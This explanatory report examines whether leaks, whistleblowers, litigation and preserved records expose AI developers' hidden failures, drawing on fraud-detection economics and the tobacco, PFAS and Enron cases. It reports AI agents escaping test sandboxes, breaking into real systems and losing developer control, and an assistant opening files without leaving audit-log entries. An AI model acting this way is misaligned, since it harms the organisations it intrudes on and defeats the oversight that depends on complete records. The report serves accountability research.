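# Whether leaks, whistleblowers and preserved records expose AI developers' concealed failures

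## How a failure stays hidden and how it comes out

Companies that develop artificial intelligence hold most of the evidence about how it fails. When an AI model runs, the developer can store a transcript of the inputs, the outputs, any actions the model took and, if the company keeps it, the model's written reasoning. Customers see their own conversations, while regulators, journalists and academics see mostly what the company publishes. If a model misbehaves during internal testing, or in a way no user would notice, people outside the company usually learn of it only if someone tells them or they obtain a record of it. Leaks, whistleblowers and preserved records can all expose such failures, but it is much harder to say how often they do so compared with how often failures stay hidden.

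*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. It said outsiders know too little about areas including training data, safety practices, testing before release and effects after release. Legislators have mostly worked with outsiders' dependence on the companies for information instead of trying to end it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says California trusts the companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to disclose evidence about risk, and gives government bodies the power to check it. State law officers also begin by asking companies for information. After AI agents (systems that act on computers with little supervision) belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, 15 states jointly demanded transparency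 from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### Four ways a failure stays hidden

A concealed failure is one that a developer knows about but either says nothing about or gives an incomplete or misleading account of to people it affects or answers to. An unread failure is recorded in the developer's own logs, but nobody there has noticed it yet. For some failures, no record exists.

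In November 2026, California accused OpenAI of staying silent about losing control of its agents. The state alleged that the company had admitted to the attorney general's office that this happened over 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That is more than OpenAI had told the public or outside researchers had found. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court has tested the allegations. Even if the count is right, it doesn't establish how much OpenAI concealed. The company had begun to disclose some incidents voluntarily, and the total doesn't show how serious each one was or when anyone at OpenAI first knew of it. Records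 of some incidents may have gone unread until staff looked for them.

The clearest case of understatement involves Cruise, a San Francisco driverless car company. In October 2023 one of its cars hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The car stopped, failed to detect that the woman was underneath, and then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her more than 20 feet. Cruise had to report the crash to the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but its written report left out the dragging. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, describes the sequence in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The morning after the crash, Cruise employees tried to show the regulator a video, but the part with the dragging did not play. They handed over a copy that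 same day, but the company did not correct the written account, then or in a further report ten days after the crash. Cruise later admitted to the charge of providing a false record and agreed to pay $500,000. A partial account like this is hard to catch because most of it is true and the recipient has no obvious reason to look for more.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found failures in its own files that had gone unnoticed. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic started searching transcripts of its cybersecurity tests for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that among 141,006 test runs, staff found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the open internet from test environments that should have had no connection to it, and had broken into the systems of real organisations.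 The search took place in late July, and the earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In August, while assembling transcripts for an outside investigator, Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts that the first search had missed. It dated from January, so the evidence had gone unrecognised for about seven months.

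A later search cannot find a failure that left no record. In 2025 an employee of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, sometimes opened a file without leaving an entry in the customer's audit log, the list of who looked at what. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* is the finder's own account, so it gives only one side. By that account, Microsoft repaired the fault, rated it "important", and said it had no plans to tell customers. Microsoft said it did not issue a public vulnerability number because customers did not have to install anything. But a company that relied on the log for an investigation or for legal compliance still has gaps in it, and cannot see where they are. The fault was at first hidden because nobody had recorded it, but once Microsoft had confirmed it, Microsoft knew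 about it and kept it to itself.

A logging failure can leave some records intact. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers an eleven-month lapse in which a software setting disabled both the filters and the logging of whatever they would have flagged, on platforms open to roughly 50,000 contractors. Anthropic could check for misuse afterward only because the raw transcripts survived. It ran a model over every message the contractors had sent, and staff read the suspicious conversations that remained after they set aside deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse.

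### The steps from record to exposure

A failure is exposed when people outside the developer learn of it with enough evidence to believe it. For exposure to happen and make a difference, five conditions must be met in turn. First, a record or a witness must exist. Second, someone must understand what the record shows or what the witness saw. Third, the information must reach an outsider. Fourth, other evidence must corroborate it, because a company can deny a lone account or explain it away. Fifth, someone must be able to act on it, such as a regulator with jurisdiction, a court, or a victim who can change stolen passwords.

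A developer can have the records of a failure and still misunderstand it. In July, Anthropic judged its three incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, largely because the models had written in their reasoning that they believed the targets were simulated. After a longer study, Anthropic withdrew that judgment. It concluded that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they wrote about their own beliefs. The transcripts were the same in both assessments. An outsider who obtained them in July, with less time and no access to the models, could easily have stopped at the first explanation.

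Because each step depends on the one before, a route can fail in most cases even if every step is fairly reliable. If each of the five steps had a 70% chance of succeeding once the previous ones had, the whole route would succeed about 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

### Six routes out

A developer's staff, or AI models working for them, can uncover a failure by searching back through the developer's logs. Outside investigators examine systems or records that a developer opens to them. The most frequent is METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable AI models and that studied the Hugging Face attack from inside OpenAI's offices. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, and may be able to explain the documents as well as supply them. A leak is an unauthorised, often anonymous transfer of inside information to outsiders, usually journalists.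 Courts can compel the release of records through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant material, and public authorities can demand records by subpoena before any suit begins. Under compulsory reporting, the developer must send an authority an incident report, a notice of a defined kind of failure, without being asked.

Two laws matter most for that last route. One is SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's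 Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, so the deadline does not apply to a failure that sits unnoticed in records no one has read. Only large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and only they face the law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

The other is the European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI adopted in 2024. It applies to companies based anywhere that offer their models in the EU. It includes rules for general-purpose AI models, and makers of those that pose "systemic risk" have extra duties, including reporting serious incidents. As adopted, the Act presumes such risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

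### What several routes add up to

Six imperfect routes might seem to make a decent net. If the routes work independently, and route number i exposes a given failure with probability qi, then the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − q1)(1 − q2)…(1 − qn).

The product is the chance that every route fails, and P is the chance that at least one succeeds. If four routes each have a 15% chance of exposing a concealed failure, the chance that all four fail is 0.85⁴, or about 0.52, so P is about 48%. These figures are illustrative and do not come from any measurement of AI developers, but they show why people find it reassuring to have many channels, since four weak ones together would expose nearly half of concealed failures.

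The four routes are not independent, because they all rely on the same transcript. An investigator reads it, a litigant demands it, a leaker copies it, and the author of an incident report summarises it. If the transcript does not exist, all four fail. If it exists only half the time, and each route's 15% applies only when it does, then P is half of 48%, or about 24%.

Part of that fall occurs because each route is weaker, since a route that succeeds 15% of the time when a record exists succeeds only 7.5% of the time overall. If each route instead succeeds 30% of the time when the record exists and never otherwise, its overall success rate stays at 15%, which isolates the effect of the shared record. P is then 38%. The drop from 48% to 38% comes from the routes' dependence on the same record, because each route is as likely to succeed overall as before.

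Under the harsher assumption, adding more routes does not help much. Two more at 15% would raise P from 24% to 31%, and no number of them could raise it above 50%. If developers instead kept the record nine times in ten, P would be 43% with only the original four routes. On these invented numbers, at least, a rule about keeping transcripts would raise P more than another hotline would. The main exception is that an employee who saw the failure can describe it even when no file survives, although the account is then much harder to corroborate.

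Exposure by one route can also lead to exposure by another, which the formula leaves out. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and preparing files for METR turned up an incident that the search had missed. Exposures therefore tend to cluster, and a burst of them may reflect more people looking rather than systems failing more often.

### Why a list of exposures gives no detection rate

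The detection rate is the share of all failures of a given kind that come to light. It can't be calculated from a list of exposed cases alone, because the total also includes failures that are still hidden. Twenty known cases could be 80% of 25 failures or 5% of 400, and finding a twenty-first case would not show which total is closer to the truth.

The exposed cases are also not a fair sample of the rest. They will lean towards failures that left a record, harmed someone able to complain, or happened at a company willing to search and publish. Because Anthropic searched its transcripts, it looks worse than a competitor that never searched its own. Ranking developers by the number of known incidents could therefore punish the more candid ones.

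A thorough search of a fixed set of records gets closer to the true total. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had a Claude model review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The original search had found three of the four, so its detection rate was at most 75%, and any incident that both searches missed would lower it. This estimate covers one kind of failure at one company, counts only what the company recorded, and relies on the developer's own model to review the transcripts. After the filter lapse, Anthropic saw "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", as quoted by The Next Web.

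Economists who study corporate fraud don't know the total number of frauds either, but they have estimated that about a third come to light. To do so, they had to infer how many frauds nobody had caught.

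## How much corporate wrongdoing is ever detected

The estimate that a third of corporate frauds come to light depends on the collapse of one accounting firm. In 2001 Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies, including the energy trader Enron. When Enron's accounts proved false that autumn, all of Andersen's clients came under suspicion. They had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the old books carefully. Journalists, analysts and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also searched for further scandals at these companies.

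Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, treated this as a natural experiment. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Those frauds were already under way when Andersen collapsed, so fear of the new scrutiny could not have stopped anyone from starting them.

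### Working out what nobody saw

Nobody can count the firms that cheat. It is possible to count the firms whose cheating comes to light, and their share of all firms equals the share that cheat (f) times the chance that a given fraud comes to light (d). Write N for ordinary firms and A for former Andersen clients. The ratio between the two groups' rates of exposed fraud is then

R = (fN × dN) / (fA × dA).

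Dyck and colleagues assume that Andersen's clients had cheated as often as other firms before the collapse. In that case fN equals fA, the two cancel, and R = dN / dA. They also assume that the new scrutiny caught every fraud among the former Andersen clients, which makes dA equal to 1. R then equals dN, the detection rate for ordinary firms.

Suppose that 10% of firms cheat in each of two groups, 2,400 ordinary firms and 350 former Andersen clients. That makes 240 cheats among the ordinary firms and 35 among the Andersen clients. The new scrutiny catches all 35, or 10% of the Andersen group. Ordinary scrutiny catches 80 of the 240, or 3.3% of the ordinary group. Dividing 3.3% by 10% gives 0.33. Someone who saw only the 80 and 35 exposures could work out that another 160 frauds remained hidden.

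The real results vary with what counts as fraud:

| Measure | Cases that came to light | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed directly or indirectly by an auditor | 21 | 0.29 |
| Corrections to published accounts, other than clerical errors | 168 | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud alleged in shareholder lawsuits | 63 | 0.47 |
| Accounting enforcement releases from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 59 | 0.52 |

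The economists' preferred estimate, which pools only the auditor-exposed frauds and the corrections to accounts, is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. New auditors were well placed to find false accounts but had little chance of finding, say, a price-fixing deal that a company had kept from its shareholders. The SEC had little to gain from cases connected to an auditor that no longer existed. More of the frauds in the last two rows therefore probably went undetected despite the scrutiny, which would make 0.47 and 0.52 too high. Pooling all four measures gives 0.38, with an interval of 0.30 to 0.49.

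Dividing the share of firms with detected fraud by the detection rate gives an estimate of how common fraud is. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large firms were committing a securities fraud that later led to a shareholder lawsuit. Dividing by a detection rate of 0.33 gives about 10% of large firms, with an interval of 7% to 14%. However, the 0.33 rate comes from two other measures of fraud, and using the rate for the lawsuits themselves, 0.47, would give about 7%. The term "fraud" is also used loosely here, because the companies settled and no court ruled on whether anyone had meant to deceive.

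### Which way the errors push

If the new scrutiny missed some frauds, the method overstates detection. In the example above, if it had caught only 28 of the 35 cheating Andersen clients, the Andersen group's rate would fall to 8% and the ratio would rise to about 0.42, although the true detection rate for ordinary firms was still 0.33. The Enron scandal probably also made people look harder at every other company. If that had raised the number caught among ordinary firms from 80 to 120, the ratio would be 0.5, well above the detection rate in normal times. Because both errors make the estimate too high, Dyck and colleagues describe their detection rate as an upper bound.

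The estimate could be too low if Andersen's clients cheated more often than other firms. If 20% of them had been cheating and scrutiny had caught them all, the ratio would be 0.17, half the true rate. So the upper bound holds only if the two groups cheated equally often.

The economists tested this with eight measures covering 1998 to 2000, and Andersen's clients did not look significantly worse on any of them. Auditors exposed fraud at 1.9% of Andersen's clients and 2.0% of other firms. Corrections to accounts were somewhat more common among Andersen's clients, at 16.4% against 13.7%, but the gap could be chance. Exposed frauds are a weak test because clients of a lax auditor might cheat more often and be caught less often. Statistical scores that flag suspicious patterns in accounts avoid part of that problem, and Andersen's clients looked no worse on those, and sometimes better.

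A second comparison covered 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny had faded. If Andersen's clients were more dishonest, exposures among them should have stayed high. If the scrutiny had only brought forward discoveries that would have happened anyway, ordinary firms should have caught up, pushing the ratio above 1. The ratios were 0.98 for SEC releases and 1.12 for corrections, which supports the method. The ratio for lawsuits was 0.63, which was not statistically different from 1, but the estimate is too imprecise to be very reassuring.

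The auditor-exposed figure is the least reliable of the four because it depends on 21 cases. Leaving out communications and transport companies doubles it, from 0.29 to 0.59. The figure for corrections, by contrast, stays between 0.31 and 0.37 whichever of seven industries the economists left out. The claim that a third of fraud is detected therefore depends heavily on corrections to accounts, many of which are less serious than what most people would call fraud. Other methods can give very different answers. Dyck and colleagues cite a 2018 model by Anastasia Zakolyukina, which gives a detection rate of only 6% for accounting manipulation.

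### Who brings fraud to light

In an earlier study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined who had exposed the frauds that did come out. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 and narrowed them to 216 alleged frauds by removing small companies, dismissed cases and settlements below $3 million, among others. For each fraud, they read about 800 news articles to find who had started the exposure. The source they identified was often not the most famous one. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive whom the press called the Enron whistleblower.

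In about 30% of cases the company itself revealed the fraud, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Of the other 152 cases, employees exposed 17%, short sellers 14.5%, the media 13%, industry regulators 13%, auditors about 10% and the SEC only 7%. When the economists gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24%. The employees' share may be too low, since a journalist who seemed to have found a story independently might have had a secret tip from inside the company.

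Access to information explains part of this pattern. Employees come across evidence at work, while short sellers have to piece it together from published accounts. The economists estimated that lacking inside access made a potential informant 15 percentage points less likely to be the one who exposed a fraud, although this effect disappeared when they gave more weight to larger cases. Auditors also have access, but exposing a client can lose them business. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way.

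Of the employees who exposed fraud and whose names became public, 82% alleged that they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly. But under the False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government, an informant can receive between 15% and 30% of the money the government recovers. Health care employees have more opportunities to claim this reward because their companies take in a lot of public money. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. In three settled cases in the sample, informants received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

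Dyck and colleagues considered other explanations for the gap. Frivolous suits were less common in health care than elsewhere, which is evidence against the idea that rewards encouraged baseless accusations. Regulation did not predict whether employees exposed wrongdoing, as might be expected if employees in regulated industries felt a stronger duty to speak. Companies with fewer layers of management, where more staff can see what executives do, did have more employee informants. Health care companies might have fewer layers, but the health care effect remained after the economists allowed for that.

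This is decent evidence that financial rewards lead insiders to report fraud, although the numbers are small. The published percentages imply about 22 health care cases, nine of them exposed by employees. They also show only who exposed the known frauds. If rewarded employees mostly reported frauds that a journalist or regulator would have found later, rewards could increase the share exposed by employees without raising the overall detection rate by much.

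### How long a secret lasts

The fraud studies start with companies, but researchers can also start with the people keeping a secret and estimate how long they can all stay quiet. Grimes (2016) modeled this in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* to argue that some popular conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, would need too many people to keep quiet for too long.

Grimes supposes that everyone who knows a secret has the same small probability, p, of giving it away in any year, whether by accident or on purpose, and that a single leak is enough to expose it. If N people know, the chance that at least one of them gives it away in a year is

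φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Treating φ as a steady yearly rate, the chance of exposure within t years is

L = 1 − e^(−φt).

For a small group, the risk is very close to N × p × t, so doubling either the number of people or the length of time roughly doubles it.

To estimate p, Grimes used three secrets that had come out, and assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of being exposed by the time it was. He treated PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme, as a secret that 30,000 people kept for six years. For the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, he used 6,700 people and 25 years, and for faulty forensic work at the FBI, 500 people and six years. This gave leak rates of about 4 in a million per person per year for PRISM and Tuskegee, and 245 in a million for the FBI. Grimes used the lowest rate, to favour the conspirators,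 and still found that a moon-landing hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have had a 95% chance of exposure within four years.

Three days after publication, a reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* an error in how Grimes treated groups that shrink as members die. Grimes's curves showed the cumulative chance of exposure rising and then falling, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. Grimes (2016) fixed the equation in *Correction*. The error did not affect the version for groups of constant size, which the main results used.

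The model also handles large groups oddly. Because φ is a probability, it can't exceed 1, so the model never gives more than one expected leak per unit of time, however many people know the secret. In 2016 Grimes measured time in years, and a cancer cure suppressed by 714,000 drug company staff would take just over three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used the same leak rate but measured time in weeks, and a plot involving about 887,000 drug company staff would take 45 weeks. Most of that difference comes from the change of unit, which hardly matters for small groups.

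The weak data affect estimates for groups of every size. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that three cases are far too few, that none involved a group of 10 or 20 people, and that the headcounts were guesses. The PRISM figure is the agency's entire workforce, but only hundreds or even tens of people might have known about the programme. Counting people who knew nothing makes people look better at keeping secrets than they are. Grimes did this on purpose, because a low leak rate made his case against conspiracy theories harder to prove, but it makes the rate a poor guide to how people behave.

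The fullest critique is Hagen's *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). All three of Grimes's secrets came out, and excluding secrets that never did raises the estimated leak rate. Tuskegee is also an odd example of a secret, because the researchers published their results in medical journals while they were deceiving the men. Grimes counted from 1947, when withholding penicillin became indefensible, but the deception had begun in 1932. Using 40 years instead of 25 would cut the leak rate from that case by more than a third.

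Hagen also disputes the assumption that one leak is enough to expose a secret. In 2006, Mark Klein, a technician at the phone company AT&T, alleged that his employer was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Newspapers reported it and Congress took an interest, but little came of it. When Edward Snowden exposed the agency's surveillance in 2013, he had documents to prove the claims. Grimes's model therefore gives, at best, the chance that someone talks, but exposure also requires other people to believe them.

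### A dozen people and eight months

Applied to a group of 12 over eight months, Grimes's lowest leak rate gives

12 × 0.00000409 × (8/12) ≈ 0.000033,

or about 1 in 30,600. The FBI rate gives about 1 in 510. Yet a secret of roughly that size did get out. About a dozen OpenAI staff debated in June 2025 whether to alert police to a ChatGPT user who later became the suspect in the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada, a debate made public eight months later by The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026).

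This report includes this case because it leaked, so the case can't show how often such secrets leak. Similarly, one person winning a lottery at odds of 1 in 30,600 doesn't show that the odds were wrong, since there may have been 30,600 tickets.

Still, AI companies are very unlikely to have had tens of thousands of comparable secrets. If they had 100, the chance that at least one would leak within eight months is about 0.3% at the lowest rate and about 18% at the FBI rate. The estimates of how many people knew each secret could explain much of the difference between these rates. If 300 people knew about PRISM, the leak rate from that case would be 100 times higher, and the chance that one of a dozen people would leak a secret within eight months would be about 1 in 300.

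The number of people who knew at OpenAI is also uncertain. A dozen took part in the debate, but others may have heard about it, and the newspaper's sources may not have been in the room. The pressure to talk also changed over time. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* places the shooting only the week before the news came out. Nothing had become public in the months before the eight killings, when the debate concerned a banned account. Grimes's model assigns both periods the same daily risk of a leak. A more realistic version would let the leak rate jump when a secret turns out to have mattered, so a failure with no visible victim could stay hidden much longer.

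### What carries over to AI developers

The finding that insiders are important probably applies best to AI developers. Their employees see test results and internal arguments that outsiders don't, much as employees of a fraudulent company see its invoices. They can also tip off journalists who have no access. The health care result suggests that rewards would bring more of them forward, but the False Claims Act pays whistleblowers only for reporting fraud against the government. An employee whose company misled the public about a model, but didn't defraud the government, couldn't claim a reward under it.

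The one-third figure is much harder to apply to AI developers. The Andersen experiment worked because public companies publish accounts every year to a common standard and an outside firm checks them, so the new auditors had old books to examine and rules for identifying errors in them. AI developers have no equally settled standard for reporting how their models fail, and no routine outside audit of those reports comparable to a financial one. A new examiner might find a troubling test result and still have no agreed way to decide whether the company had misreported it.

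AI developers also have fewer rules to break. Each of the fraud measures relies on a formal event, such as a correction, an enforcement release or a lawsuit. Law firms reliably sue large public companies when their share price drops sharply, so a major fraud that becomes public nearly always leads to a lawsuit that can be counted. Keeping quiet about an AI model's bad behaviour may not break any law or affect the share price, so even if the facts become public, they may never appear in any list of violations.

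Only a handful of companies train the largest AI models, which is also too few for this kind of comparison. The economists had 2,757 companies and still found only 21 frauds exposed by auditors. If a scandal put a fifth of the large AI developers under intense scrutiny, that might mean one company, and nobody could tell whether it had failed more often than its rivals or had only been examined more closely. Small teams also have fewer people who might talk. If only a dozen people know something, each has a stronger reason to keep quiet, because the employer would have few suspects if it leaked.

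Dyck and colleagues observe that few frauds, if any, can happen without the knowledge of several employees. An AI model, however, can misbehave without any human knowing, leaving the only evidence in logs too large for anyone to read through. Paying or protecting informants can help expose failures that people conceal, but a failure no one has noticed has no potential informant until a person or another model finds it in the logs.

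## What suppressed records in other industries show

Older industries offer better evidence of how long a concealed failure lasts and what finally exposes it, because courts and researchers have had decades to go through their files. Detection rates don't show either. Cigarette makers, chemical manufacturers, an energy trader and its auditor, a carmaker and several drug companies all held damaging information that took about four to forty years to reach the public.

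### Tobacco

In 1953 Claude Teague, a scientist at the cigarette company R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the research on cancer and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. The following January, the leading American cigarette makers published a newspaper advertisement saying they believed their products were not harmful and promising to cooperate with public health officials. In 1958 three British scientists, at least one of them from British American Tobacco, toured the American companies. They reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer.

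This history comes from *Decades of Deceit* by Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton (1999), who represented Minnesota in its lawsuit against the industry. They are not neutral, but they give a file number for each company document so that readers can check it.

The companies could not keep the danger of smoking secret for long, since the US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that it caused lung cancer in men. But they hid how much they had known, which mattered a great deal in court. In 1960 a jury found for the industry in a case about one smoker's lung cancer, and the trial judge was sure the jurors had not accepted that smoking caused it. Teague's review was in R.J. Reynolds's files at the time. In 1970 David Hardy, an outside lawyer for the industry, warned the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson that proof of what a company knew would have a devastating effect on a judge and jury.

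Lawyers also helped keep the research hidden. In American courts, a company can usually refuse to hand over confidential communications with its lawyers, a protection called privilege. R.J. Reynolds claimed privilege over more than 2,500 scientific reports by one employee, Frank Colby, arguing that he had written them as a consultant to the legal department. When Minnesota's lawyers asked Colby whether the work had really been for the whole company, he replied that it was "channeled through the lawyers".

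The first large breach came from a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson. Merrell Williams, a paralegal there, began taking copies of its documents in 1988. Over the next four years Williams approached an anti-smoking campaigner, a retired investigative reporter and federal prosecutors, but none of them made the papers public. The reporter thought publishing them was too great a legal risk. In 1994 Williams met lawyers who were preparing to sue the industry, and about 4,000 pages soon reached Congress. Exposure came six years after the first copying, even though Williams spent much of that time trying to find someone to take the documents.

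An anonymous sender also mailed a set to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), who gave it to the university library. Brown & Williamson sued to have the papers removed and lost, and California's Supreme Court rejected its appeal, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library. In a paper for the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, McDermott objects that Williams stole the documents, that many were plainly privileged, and that the tactics used against the tobacco companies damaged legal privilege, which other clients rely on.

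Minnesota and a health insurer, Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota, sued the tobacco industry in August 1994, and the companies eventually produced about 35 million pages. Cases in the 1980s had produced about 1.7 million, according to Walburn (1999), *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents*. Many observers thought that the leak and earlier lawsuits had already revealed nearly everything of interest. The industry offered to hand over only what it had produced before, and Minnesota refused. Brown & Williamson, which had produced 1,350 pages before 1994, eventually produced more than four million. Philip Morris went from about 140,000 to more than six million.

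The tobacco companies resisted handing over their documents. Their lawyers claimed not to understand terms such as "addictive" and "smoking and health" in Minnesota's requests. The companies also spent 16 months fighting an order to produce the indexes they had made to their own files. The judge calculated that five lawyers working 12 hours a day, at a minute a page, would need nine years to read the nine million pages then expected. At the same rate, 35 million pages would take about 37 years. Without an index, the plaintiffs could have received every important document and never found most of them.

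The companies withheld another 230,000 documents as privileged. Privilege does not cover communications that further a crime or fraud, and Minnesota argued that the industry had used its lawyers to deceive the public about health. A special master, a lawyer the judge appointed to review the claims, examined a random sample from each category of documents and some that Minnesota had chosen. The special master found that industry lawyers had played a leading role in suppressing research, and recommended releasing about 39,000 documents, or 17% of those withheld. Minnesota received them in April 1998, after the US Supreme Court refused to intervene, and the case settled a month later for more than $6 billion.

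The settlements required the companies to keep their documents open to the public. *Open doorway to truth*, a retrospective on the Minnesota trial, puts the total released at about 70 million pages. The UCSF archive held 17,893,389 documents by November 2024 (Glantz 2024, *UCSF adds 151k Juul documents to Truth Tobacco Documents Library*) and has since grown to about 20 million (Glantz, *UCSF Makes Internal Firearm Industry Documents Public*).

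Even an archive of that size has gaps. In a 1969 memo, R.J. Reynolds's research director told the legal department that the company would remove certain research reports from its files if its defence in court required it. The Associated Press reported that nothing introduced in court that day suggested the company had done so. American Tobacco never fully obeyed orders to produce its research, and the judge told jurors they could assume the missing material was unfavourable. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration*, a later study that used the archive, notes that companies still withhold some key documents as privileged or confidential.

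### DuPont, 3M and PFAS

PFAS are a large family of synthetic chemicals that resist water, grease and heat and break down very slowly in the environment and the body. 3M made one called C8, or PFOA, and DuPont used it to manufacture Teflon. *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) analyses 39 internal documents from the two companies, dated 1961 to 2006. Robert Bilott, a lawyer who sued DuPont, obtained them through discovery.

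In 1961 DuPont's chief toxicologist reported that chemicals used to make Teflon enlarged the livers of rats even at low doses, and recommended handling them "with extreme care". By 1970 a DuPont laboratory had found C8 highly toxic when inhaled. In 1979 the laboratory reported that two dogs had died after a single dose of a closely related compound. DuPont did not publish these findings.

In 1978 a DuPont doctor found that an unusually large share of employees working near Teflon had raised liver enzymes, a possible sign of liver damage. DuPont had the samples retested. The two laboratories it used defined a normal result differently, and DuPont chose the more permissive definition, which allowed it to report no conclusive evidence of a health problem. Around 1980 a survey of eight pregnancies among exposed workers found two babies with eye or facial defects. Eight pregnancies are far too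 few to prove that C8 was the cause, but DuPont moved female employees away from the chemical while telling staff that it knew of no evidence linking C8 to birth defects at the company.

A 1998 lawsuit over waste DuPont had dumped on a family's land uncovered the first of these records and was settled in 2001. Federal law already required companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about substantial risks from their chemicals. In 2004, the EPA used evidence from the lawsuit to take action against DuPont for failing to do so. DuPont paid $16.45 million in penalties and environmental projects, less than 2% of what it earned in a year from products that relied on C8. The reporting duty did not bring the information out, but it gave the EPA grounds to act after a private lawsuit revealed it.

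Gaber and colleagues give two figures for how long the companies knew of the danger before the public did: 40 years in their summary and at least 21 years in their results. The longer figure seems to run from the 1970 toxicity finding to 2011, when a scientific panel set up under a legal settlement began linking C8 to human disease, so it compares an early warning with much stronger proof. In the 1980s, independent scientists were publishing animal studies that showed liver damage. The gap for comparable evidence is therefore probably nearer 20 years than 40, though the public waited longer to learn what the companies had known.

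The 39 documents are a small set from one lawyer's cases, so they can't show everything the companies studied. Still, Gaber and colleagues found more silence than manufactured doubt in them, which suggests a different method from the tobacco industry's. Silence may be easier to maintain, because a company that makes no public claim gives outsiders nothing to check.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

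Enron overstated its profits for about four years before it corrected its accounts in November 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, kept its own records of Enron's accounts. In October 2001, as the SEC began to question Enron, an Andersen lawyer reminded the audit team of the firm's policy on discarding documents. Staff then shredded paper and deleted emails on a large scale. They stopped on November 9, the day after the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena.

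Andersen disclosed the destruction in January 2002, and a jury convicted the firm of obstruction that June. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge's instructions had allowed jurors to convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. By then the firm had almost ceased to exist. The lawyer's reminder and the email that ended the shredding both survived, but nobody can establish everything the destroyed papers contained.

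The statute that prosecutors used against Andersen made it a crime to persuade someone else to destroy records, but it did not clearly cover a person who destroyed them alone. Congress closed that gap in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Under one provision, anyone who destroys a record to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not yet begun, faces up to 20 years in prison. Another makes it a crime to destroy records to keep them out of an official proceeding. The Act also required auditors to keep their working papers for five years, which the SEC extended to seven.

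Only the rule for auditors requires anyone to keep records in advance. The criminal provisions depend on intent, so a company does not break them by routinely deleting old files with no investigation in mind. An AI developer's transcripts may contain a failure that nobody reads for months, and a short deletion schedule could remove the evidence before anyone has a reason to save it.

### Volkswagen

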